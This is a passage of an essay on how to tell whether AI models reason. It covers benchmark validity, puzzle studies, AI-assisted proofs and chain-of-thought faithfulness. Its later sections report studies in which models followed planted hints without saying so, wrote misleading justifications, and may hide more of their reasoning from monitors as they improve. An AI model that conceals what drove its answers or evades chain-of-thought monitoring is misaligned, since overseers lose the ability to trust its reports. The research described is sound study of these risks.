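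Keeping a puzzle secret prevents a solver from remembering its answer, but the solver may still use a rule that the designer didn't intend. Mitchell's group found that people who solved a grid stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, and models about 70 percent. At those rates, if a model and a person both solved 80 percent of the grids, the model would have solved about 56 percent of all the grids with the intended rule, and the person about 72 percent.

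A solver who finds an unexpected rule that fits all the examples has still found a rule and applied it, which may well be reasoning on the procedural definition. But the solver lacks the concept the puzzle was about. Mitchell's result is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that these models see the grids as people do than against the claim that they reason.

### What the names of benchmarks promise

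Much of the trouble comes from naming a test after something broader than what it measures. The Winograd schemas tested pronouns, but their designers took success to mean common sense. The same thing has happened with *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know and want. Models did well on standard psychological tests of it, so researchers at the Allen Institute for AI split the ability into parts, as IEEE Spectrum describes. In one of their stories, a supermarket shopper picks up a closed packet of mouldy crisps. The models could usually tell that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but they were bad at predicting that the shopper would buy the crisps anyway. They did much better when reminded of their own earlier answer, so they had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, which a single score for "theory of mind" would not have shown.

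In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues published *Measuring What Matters*, a review of whether 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences measure what they claim to measure. They had 29 experts read the papers and found that many benchmarks claimed to measure abilities whose definitions are disputed. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, a serious gap because the argument over GSM-Symbolic was largely about which drops in score were bigger than chance. Mitchell argued in an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine that we still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

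Experiments with altered questions are a better way to estimate how many passes were false positives than flaws like these. A vague definition, for example, can make a score hard to interpret even if every right answer came from good reasoning. The experiments' results vary too much for a rate from one benchmark to be applied to another. On HANS, models that had seemed competent failed almost completely when the shortcut stopped working. On GSM1k, the worst models lost eight points and the best lost almost none.

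The strongest models' scores generally fell least when researchers changed the school mathematics questions. You would expect this if the models were learning to reason about such problems, but also if they had practised on a wider range of problems, so that fewer of the changes were new to them. The two explanations predict different results on problems unlike anything in the training data, and school mathematics has very few of those.

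### What each repair rules out

Researchers have found several ways to make reasoning tests harder to pass without reasoning. Each method addresses some alternative explanations for a pass but leaves others open.

| Repair | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, as in GSM1k | Remembered answers | Long practice on the same type of question |
| New names and numbers, as in GSM-Symbolic | Remembered answers to the exact question | A remembered method that the model applies without understanding |
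| Questions where a shortcut fails, as in HANS | That shortcut | Other shortcuts |
| Marking paired questions together | Ignoring the word that decides the answer | Separate clues in both questions |
| Keeping the questions secret | Training on the test itself | Training on similar questions |
| Marking the rule as well as the answer | Many right answers from unintended rules | A stated rule that the model didn't use |

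These repairs work best in combination. To test whether a model can keep track of Ann's trophies, you could write new stories, keep them off the internet, and pair them so that Ann "takes two away" in one and "takes two photographs" in the other. A model that subtracts whenever it reads "takes two" would get one of each pair wrong. You could also ask how many trophies there were after each step, which would catch a model that had learned only that the answers to such stories are usually small.

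Test questions don't stay secret, either. To test a company's model, you normally have to send the questions to the company's computers. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on the GSM1k questions, but held back a few extra problems in case they did. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so a high score on it is now much weaker evidence than it was in 2024.

Another repair is to correct faulty questions. Nwadike and colleagues report that researchers who checked existing benchmarks question by question found ambiguous wording and wrong official answers. Correcting these sometimes changed which model ranked first. These errors matter more as models improve. If 3 percent of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that reasons perfectly will score about 97 percent, and a model that scores 100 percent has probably had access to the official answers.

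Variant tests need the same checking, since changing a question can make it harder, ambiguous or wrong. The simplest check is to give both versions to people. In the GSM1k study, people did no worse on the new problems than on the old ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect a change of names to confuse a schoolchild who understood mathematics, but they gave no scores from schoolchildren. If children's marks had fallen as far as the models' did when the question mentioned that Oliver's kiwis differed in size, the likeliest explanation would have been a badly written question.

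## Easy errors and new proofs from the same systems

In 2026 AI models helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they also miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture. People who heard about only one of these results would probably reach opposite views on whether the models can reason, depending on which one they heard about. To judge the results together, we need to know why the models failed on the easy questions and how they might have produced the proofs without reasoning.

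### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, several of the Apple researchers who created GSM-Symbolic reopened the argument about reasoning models with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The study used puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules.

The best known of these is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take at least 31 and eight take at least 255. In the other puzzles, the models had to swap red and blue checkers along a line, rearrange stacks of blocks, and ferry actors and their agents across a river. No actor could be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent was there too.

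The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times per model at each size, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower nearly every time, but models began to fail at eight disks.

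Two other results looked worse for the models. As the puzzles grew, the models first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they were mostly well under their length limit. The researchers also put a complete method for solving the tower in the prompt, so a model only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same size.

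Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk tower but only about four in the river puzzle, and that it failed to get three pairs across, which takes 11 moves. They suggested that the web has fewer examples of larger river puzzles. Models that relied on approximate retrieval from their training data would show this gap between the two puzzles.

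### How much of the collapse the critics explained

Critics quickly pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible to answer correctly. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated that each move in the tower puzzle takes about eight tokens. A 13-disk solution takes 8,191 moves, so it would need about 65,500 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000.

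The output limit explains the failures at 13 disks and above, but it can't explain why the models began to fail with fewer disks. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,000 tokens. Even after 20,000 tokens of reasoning, a model that wrote out this solution would have used about a third of its allowance.

Some of the river puzzles also had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, but six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that small. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author, Alex Lawsen, credited Claude with most of the writing, objected that the study's automatic marking had missed this. A model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. But the puzzle with three pairs does have a solution, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that one too.

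A better explanation for failures on the tower is that small chances of error add up over many moves. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it gets *m* moves right in a row with probability *p*ᵐ. For illustration, a model that makes a mistake on 0.27 percent of moves would solve the eight-disk tower about half the time.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of making no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
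| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% |

On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model is as accurate on each move of the longest puzzle as on each move of the shortest. It would also explain why giving the model the method didn't help. Someone who already knows how to solve the tower gains nothing from being told how, and can still make a mistake while writing out 255 moves.

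But a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 on the 12-disk tower, yet got past move 100 with ten disks. At a constant error rate of 0.27 percent, it would fail that early only about one time in eight. If those early failures were typical, the model was making more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle. Together with the shorter chains of thought, this suggests that the models stopped working through the moves carefully when a puzzle looked too long.

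Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer also tried giving models tools. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed a solvable version of the river puzzle, with five pairs and a boat for three, and it sometimes called such puzzles "logically impossible". When it could write and run programs, it solved that puzzle and then one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan for the 20 pairs was wrong, but it found the error by running a simulation and switched to a plan that worked. GPT-4o had the same tools but gave an invalid solution and did not detect the error.

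The success with five pairs is weak evidence of reasoning. Both models typically wrote a standard program, which they could have memorized from their training data, and the computer then searched through the possible sequences of crossings. With 20 pairs there are too many sequences to try, so o4-mini's recovery is more impressive, although it is only one case. The lack of tools also doesn't excuse o4-mini's claim that the puzzle was impossible, because failing to find a way across doesn't justify saying that none exists.

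Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have this problem, and he told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Tal Linzen's laboratory had published results similar to Apple's. A good retest would leave out the unsolvable puzzles and report how many mistakes a model makes per move at each size. If that rate stayed constant as the puzzles grew, the collapse would reflect only the length of the solutions. The retest should also include puzzles with unfamiliar rules, because a new model could easily have been trained on the Tower of Hanoi.

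### When a failure is a false negative

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers who compare people with machines often neglect the difference between competence and performance. He wanted "species-fair" comparisons, in which both work under similar constraints. Few people could dictate 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without looking at the disks, but we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand the puzzle.

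You can test whether a failure is a false negative by removing the suspected obstacle without changing the reasoning the task requires. If the system then succeeds, the obstacle caused the failure, provided your help didn't do the reasoning for it. Giving the model more room to write is fair, because it still has to work out each move. Letting it use a program that tries every crossing is fair if you want to know whether it can work out how to solve the puzzle, but less fair if you want to know whether it can search for itself.

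You can also use this test when a model gets a question about a picture wrong. If it answers correctly once you describe the picture in words, it probably misread the picture.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped in 136 families of four. Those in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, wording or layout. The researchers kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question, which typically took about a minute.

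They asked each model every question six times. The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The top five averaged 86 percent on this measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 19 percent.

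The people were right only 91 percent of the time on a single try, and the best models did better. The researchers didn't ask the people for 16 right answers in a row. They also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions. The exam is good evidence that the models still make some silly mistakes, but it doesn't show that they make more than people do.

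Mistakes in seeing accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Models misjudged an object's position or direction, or miscounted objects, especially when one partly hid another. Someone with poor eyesight might make the same mistakes, and we wouldn't take them as evidence of poor reasoning. The researchers also varied how much text the models wrote before answering. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote less, its score on the strict measure fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on visual ones. Most of its visual mistakes therefore don't seem to come from too little reasoning.

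In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar question than the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed the detail that answer depended on. These mistakes count most against the presumption that a model reasons, because the question tests whether it can notice the change and work out the consequences. They are also the mistakes we would expect from approximate retrieval. But people make them too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

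Kelly and colleagues concluded that a lack of ability rarely explains the best models' failures, since those models got at least one answer right in nearly every family. This argument is weak because the measure allows 16 tries. Someone who guessed right one time in four would get at least one right answer 99 percent of the time.

The researchers have better evidence for the same conclusion. When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one of its four questions. The model got the other three right all six times, and guessing with a one-in-four chance would produce 18 right answers in a row only about once in 69 billion attempts. The model must have had a reliable way of answering questions of that type, and something particular about the fourth question made it fail. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question,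 so they probably have the same weakness.

### From olympiad problems to open ones

Mathematics competitions give new problems every year, so a model can't have memorised the answers if it takes the test soon after the contest. In spring 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave several leading models the problems from that year's US olympiad and had experts mark the proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the marks, and the other models all scored below 5 percent. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Marcus and Davis wrote that even very successful mathematicians might mention such a medal on their CVs all their lives, as Quanta Magazine reported.

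The models that won gold were different from the ones that had failed in the spring, and the two contests had different problems. The low scores were accurate for the models that got them, but anyone who took them as a limit on models of this type would have been wrong within four months. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose almost as sharply. In September 2026 QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the best model in July 2025.

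Models have also made progress on problems that, unlike Olympiad problems, nobody had solved. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. By late May 2025 a team of mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, thought an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months. He also noticed that the system worked better when the team gave the language model encouraging phrases such as "You can do this", though he didn't know why.

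In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for instance, can form at most five such pairs, when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. The model solved the problem in a single attempt, and Bubeck indicated that it had worked without a proof checker.

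These successes are compatible with silly mistakes on easy questions, partly because people measure the two differently. Kelly and colleagues' strict measure counts a family as failed after one wrong answer in 16, while a proof counts as a success however many failed attempts came before it. If a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 95 percent chance of proving it at least once in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), though a person or program has to recognise which attempt was right.

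### How Alpöge, Claude and Lean divided the work

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how complicated it can be to say who, or what, did the reasoning. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as you count higher. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis implies a very tight limit on the estimate's error. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as the claim that all the values at which a certain function, the *zeta function*, equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones.

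According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a member of staff had already asked an unreleased version of Claude to try this problem that summer. It didn't find a proof, but it raised the proportion of these zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

The successful proof is based on an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution with high *multiplicity*, which means that each solution counts as a zero several times. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros counted this way, so if each solution counts three times, there can be at most four solutions. But multiplicity depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

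In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Levent Alpöge described how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right setting for the real problem. They needed a substitute for multiplicity, so they looked at chains of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of length √X to study the primes up to X, which means a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that Claude had made tens of suggestions like it.

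Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude, by his account, supplied many of the ideas that made it work. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and outsiders have to rely mostly on his account of who thought of what. Ideas also came from elsewhere. His timeline begins on 6 October with an announcement by OpenAI about Stepanov's method and ends with the proof on 16 November.

The finished proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. The checking mattered because claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026). Experts had already confirmed that Lean's version of the hypothesis was stated correctly. Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*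 (2026) that the code proves exactly this statement and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he used Claude to run his own check on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

These checks show that the proof is correct, but they don't explain it. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, but its second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. The proof's steps support its conclusion whether or not anyone has read them all, so it would be odd to wait until a human can follow the argument before saying that it contains reasoning.

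### What a new proof rules out

People often argue that a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. This rules out the simplest form of imitation, repeating an answer from the training data, but only if outsiders know that no earlier proof existed, or at least that the model never saw one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Rumours about the proof's origin were already circulating among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The rumours aren't evidence that anything was wrong. But if a model had seen an unpublished proof, its success would show much less than if it had started from the published literature.

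Nobody has suggested that Claude copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, another mathematician published a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo attempting to prove the same thing. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

A model might also produce a new proof by recombining old ones. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that Alpöge and Claude's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But nearly every modern proof relies on a great deal of earlier work, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If this reliance means that Claude wasn't reasoning, then human mathematicians hardly ever reason either.

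A defender of approximate retrieval could reply that Wiles combined methods because he saw how each one supported the next, while a model combines them because similar text appeared together in its training data. The difference is real, but it becomes harder to maintain as proofs get longer. Pieces of mathematics that usually appear together still tend to need changes to fit a new problem, and a single gap invalidates the proof. A system that repeatedly finds pieces that fit, in problems where nobody has combined them before, must somehow be sensitive to whether they fit.

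Perhaps the proof checker supplies that sensitivity. A model could propose steps more or less blindly and keep whatever the checker accepts. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes proofs and Lean checks each step. The system solved nine open problems from Erdős's list.

A checker can make up for a model's occasional wrong steps, but not for blind guessing. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a proof takes 100 steps, with ten choices at each step and only one that leads to the proof. Blind guessing would take about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, and a checker that tested a billion every second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10²⁶. But if the model picks the right step 90 percent of the time, it will find the whole proof about once in 38,000 attempts, which a computer could easily check.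 Checking each step along the way is of limited help, because a valid step may not lead to the proof.

So a checker can turn a model that guesses well but unreliably into a system that finds proofs, but it can't do much with a model that guesses badly. The model has to contribute most of the judgement about what to try next. On the procedural definition, the model and the checker together are clearly reasoning, since they choose steps in light of earlier results and stop when they reach the goal. That doesn't establish how much the model could do alone. Bubeck's account of the unit distance proof helps with that question because, if he is right, the model had no checker to correct it.

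AlphaEvolve is a less clear case. Its scoring program grades each attempt instead of only accepting or rejecting it, so the system can improve by keeping small gains even if many of the language model's changes are poor guesses. Its 23 improved results are therefore weaker evidence about the language model than a long proof found without a checker would be.

People also choose which successes to announce. OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt each, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many problems the model tried. Leaving out the failures makes a model look more reliable than it is, but does much less to weaken the evidence that it can reason about mathematics, because a system that was only guessing would be very unlikely to produce even one long, correct proof in thousands of attempts.

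### Whether failures can prove that an ability is missing

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert responded to Apple's study in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025), arguing that "individual failures cannot be a proof of absence". His logic is right. One failure can't refute the limited claim that a system can sometimes reason, just as Masullo's faulty draft doesn't show that he can't do mathematics.

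But enough failures can still be strong evidence. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS failed nearly every time their shortcut was misleading, and the researchers had predicted this pattern from a particular account of how the models worked. Although no single mistake proved that the models weren't working out who had done what to whom, it would be unreasonable to keep believing that they were.

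Occasional mistakes without such a pattern are much less damaging. Suppose that a system that can reason would get 97 percent of some easy questions right, and one that can't would get 90 percent. A single wrong answer multiplies the odds that the system can reason by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. A right answer multiplies them by only 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08. If the system gets 97 out of 100 independent questions right, the overall effect is

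0.3³ × (0.97/0.90)⁹⁷ ≈ 39,

so the results as a whole strongly favour reasoning. Someone who saw only the three mistakes would draw the opposite conclusion.

Lambert defends the models partly by comparing them with people. As a student, he sometimes wrote out a random method he remembered to trick the marker into giving him partial credit. Someone who can reason may therefore still fake it on occasion, but the example also shows that written steps can earn marks with no reasoning behind them, which is what critics suspect of the models. Lambert answers that a system shows it can reason by using such steps to solve real problems. That is a better test than how the steps look, provided the steps contribute to the solution.

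His principle also protects only the modest claim that a system can reason at all. Failures are direct evidence against the claim that it reasons reliably, and one repeatable mistake refutes the claim that it always follows a simple method correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try, and four tries would raise the share of questions it got right at least once to only 97.9 percent. It therefore seems to have got about 2 percent of the questions, or roughly 11, wrong every time. Asking it again wouldn't help with those, and you couldn't tell from its mathematical record which ones they are.

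## What written reasoning and internal inspection reveal

Researchers study the text a model writes before answering and the activity inside its network to find out how it reached its answers. The text is easy to read when a company releases it, but it may have little to do with the answer. To understand the activity that produces the answer, researchers have to interpret a vast quantity of numbers with no obvious meaning.

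### Interfering with the written steps

Suppose a model writes "Two and one make three. Three take away two leaves one", and then answers "one". A researcher can test whether it used the first step by cutting the text off after that step, changing "three" to "five" and letting the model continue. If it now answers "three", it used the written number. If it still answers "one", it either got the answer some other way or corrected the mistake. Researchers can also delete steps or replace the whole chain of thought with irrelevant text.

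In another test, the researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, suggesting one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

### Dots instead of words

In an extreme version of the replacement test, dots replace the words. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a tiny language model, with 34 million weights and four layers, on a puzzle called 3SUM. In a simple form of the puzzle, the model gets a list of two-digit codes and has to decide whether it contains three whose first digits add up to a multiple of ten and whose second digits do too. The codes 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10.

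Some training examples had a worked solution between the question and the answer, and others had only a row of dots. With the dots, the model learned to solve the puzzle perfectly. Models that had to answer immediately failed on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. On a second puzzle, where the filler was the question repeated, the model was right 94 percent of the time.

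Dots contain no information about the puzzle, but they let the network do more calculations in parallel. If the network is an office with rows of clerks, each dot adds a desk to every row. A list of 12 codes has 66 pairs, so 66 clerks in one row could each add up a pair, and the next row could check whether any remaining code cancels one of the totals. Because dots don't add rows, Pfau and colleagues don't expect them to replace written steps in problems where each step needs the result of the one before.

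The model also had trouble learning to use the dots. It needed worked solutions that split every puzzle into the same independent parts. Solutions in which each step was chosen based on the last, as people do, weren't enough. At the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 got no benefit from filler on ordinary questions.

More recent models do get some benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports tests of two far larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On a two-step task about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61 to 70 percent. When Kimi had to add two facts together, a count to 50 between the question and the answer raised its score from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. The same filler didn't help when it came before the question. This makes sense if the models use the extra positions to work on the question, which they can't do before it appears.

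These gains are modest, and both models still got many questions wrong. But the gains show that a model can do useful work that its text doesn't record, so a model may be reasoning even when its written steps are empty.

### Steps from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues in Kambhampati's group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search program exploring it, and the correct path. For some models, the researchers replaced each search record with one from a different maze.

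Quanta Magazine reports that the swap did not make the models worse at finding paths. Even a model trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record and then gave a correct path. So in this setting, a correct answer after what looks like a search is poor evidence that the search produced it.

The experiment doesn't show that models ignore correct steps when they have them. A model trained only on records from the wrong maze must learn to find the path without them, while a model trained on correct records may learn to rely on them. A small network trained only on mazes may also learn shortcuts that wouldn't help a large model with an unfamiliar problem. To find out whether a particular model uses its steps, you have to alter the steps that model wrote.

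Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling a model's intermediate text "thoughts" is a harmful metaphor. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts the usual training of reasoning models encourages faithful chains of thought. A model rewarded only for right answers gets the same reward whether or not its text reflects how it found them.

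### Steps with little effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered steps in the chains of thought of eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights. To test a step, they cut the chain off just after it, added the words "The final result is", and measured the probability the model gave to the answer it had reached with the full chain. They then slightly changed the numbers in that step and measured the probability again.

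They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The first comparison shows whether the model needs the step when it has all the others. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the others are unreliable. A step's score is the average of the two effects:

score = ½ × (|P(intact) − P(changed)| with good earlier steps + |P(intact) − P(changed)| with bad earlier steps).

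For nearly 60 percent of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, changing the step moved the probability of the answer by an average of half a percentage point or less. The share was about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call these steps "decorative". Some of them were checks. In one example, the researchers had corrupted the earlier numbers, and the model gave a wrong answer that it would have avoided by using a correct check.

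Calling all of these steps "decorative" is too strong, because the score measures only how a step affects the answer the model would give at that moment. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model can't work out the answer until the ninth. If you change the second step and immediately ask for the answer, the model will almost certainly be wrong with or without the change, so the step scores close to zero, even though it may have been essential for writing the third. Later steps did score higher on average, as you'd expect if the measure has this fault.

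Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps from the models' reasoning. Accuracy fell only a little when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but it collapsed quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. The first result has the same weakness as the scores. If you delete "Two and one make three" from the working on Ann's trophies, the next line still begins with "Three", so the model loses no information. The second result is good evidence that the models used some of what they had written.

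There is better evidence that models write more than they need. The researchers trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened chains, after which it wrote about a third less on new MATH problems and still got 88 percent of them right. (They report a 66 percent saving, but their averages are 732 tokens before and 488 after.) So some of the original text was unnecessary, at least for a model trained to do without it. But people also write unnecessary lines when they work something out, and the other lines are still reasoning.

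### Hints that models don't mention

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test with planted hints in 2025. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of their study, they gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. The hints swayed the models, but the models often left them out of their chains of thought. The study itself, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent of the time.

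If a model takes its answer from a hint and then writes an argument for that answer, the argument is an imitation of reasoning, because it didn't lead to the answer. At least some of the unmentioned hints must have worked this way. In other cases the chain may only have been incomplete. A model could work through a question, find two options about equally plausible, and let the professor's opinion decide between them. That would be a sensible use of testimony, even if the model never mentioned the professor.

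*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models also write misleading chains of thought when nobody has planted a hint. One way to detect this is to ask a model whether one thing is bigger than another and then, in a separate conversation, whether the second is bigger than the first. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't have reached both answers by comparing the same two sizes. Reasoning models' chains were generally more faithful than those of ordinary language models, but not completely faithful.

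People are also bad at reporting why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all said no. We conclude that the shoppers' explanations are poor evidence of how they chose, but we don't take this to mean that they couldn't reason.

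The comparison is limited because the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and every later token can depend on it. So a chain can be a bad explanation and still affect the answer, just as rough notes can help a person solve a problem without explaining the solution to anyone else. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, object mainly to treating chains as explanations, and the hint experiments support that objection.

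### Models that need less writing

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower *perplexity* after their initial training were better at reasoning without writing out a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. Some changes to the design of the network also helped with this kind of reasoning.

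The same study found that later training can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows. The researchers admit that neither ability is a perfect measure of how much a chain reveals. They still expect the chains of more intelligent models to reveal less about what those models are doing.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of the link with perplexity. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, a network that runs its activity through the same layers more than once. If so, its back row of clerks can send results straight to the front row instead of writing them on a card, so the model can take more steps before it writes anything.

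Chains of thought still contain real information. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading them can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only a model's actions and outputs. Reading them would not help if they were as uninformative as a row of dots, so the words must be connected to what the model is doing, even if they leave a good deal out.

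### Reading and changing a model's activity

Researchers have to look inside the network to see what a chain leaves out. As a model processes the story about Ann, each layer turns the text so far into long lists of numbers. A *probe* is a small separate program that learns to guess a particular fact from those lists. You could run a thousand trophy stories through the model, record the lists halfway through each story, and train a probe to guess how many trophies are on the table at that point. If the probe guesses correctly on new stories, the lists contain the trophy count in some form.

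But the model may not be using that number, which could be a by-product that has no effect on its answer. A powerful probe might also be doing the sum itself, using activity that records only the words of the story.

Researchers can rule out both possibilities by changing the activity. In Ann's story there are three trophies before she takes two away. Suppose you replace the activity that seems to represent "three" with activity from a story that had five trophies at the same point. If the model subtracts two from whatever number the activity represents, its answer should change from "one" to "three". Random damage to the network could also cause a wrong answer, but it would rarely be the number you get by subtracting two from five.

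Zhao and colleagues used this kind of intervention to turn a model's use of a written step on and off. They calculated the average difference in activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. When a model had ignored a step containing a wrong number, adding this difference to the activity for that step could make the model answer incorrectly, apparently because it had started to use the step. That result isn't very convincing on its own, because many kinds of interference make a model go wrong. But subtracting the difference could make a model ignore an error that had misled it and answer correctly, which is much less likely to happen by accident.

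### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

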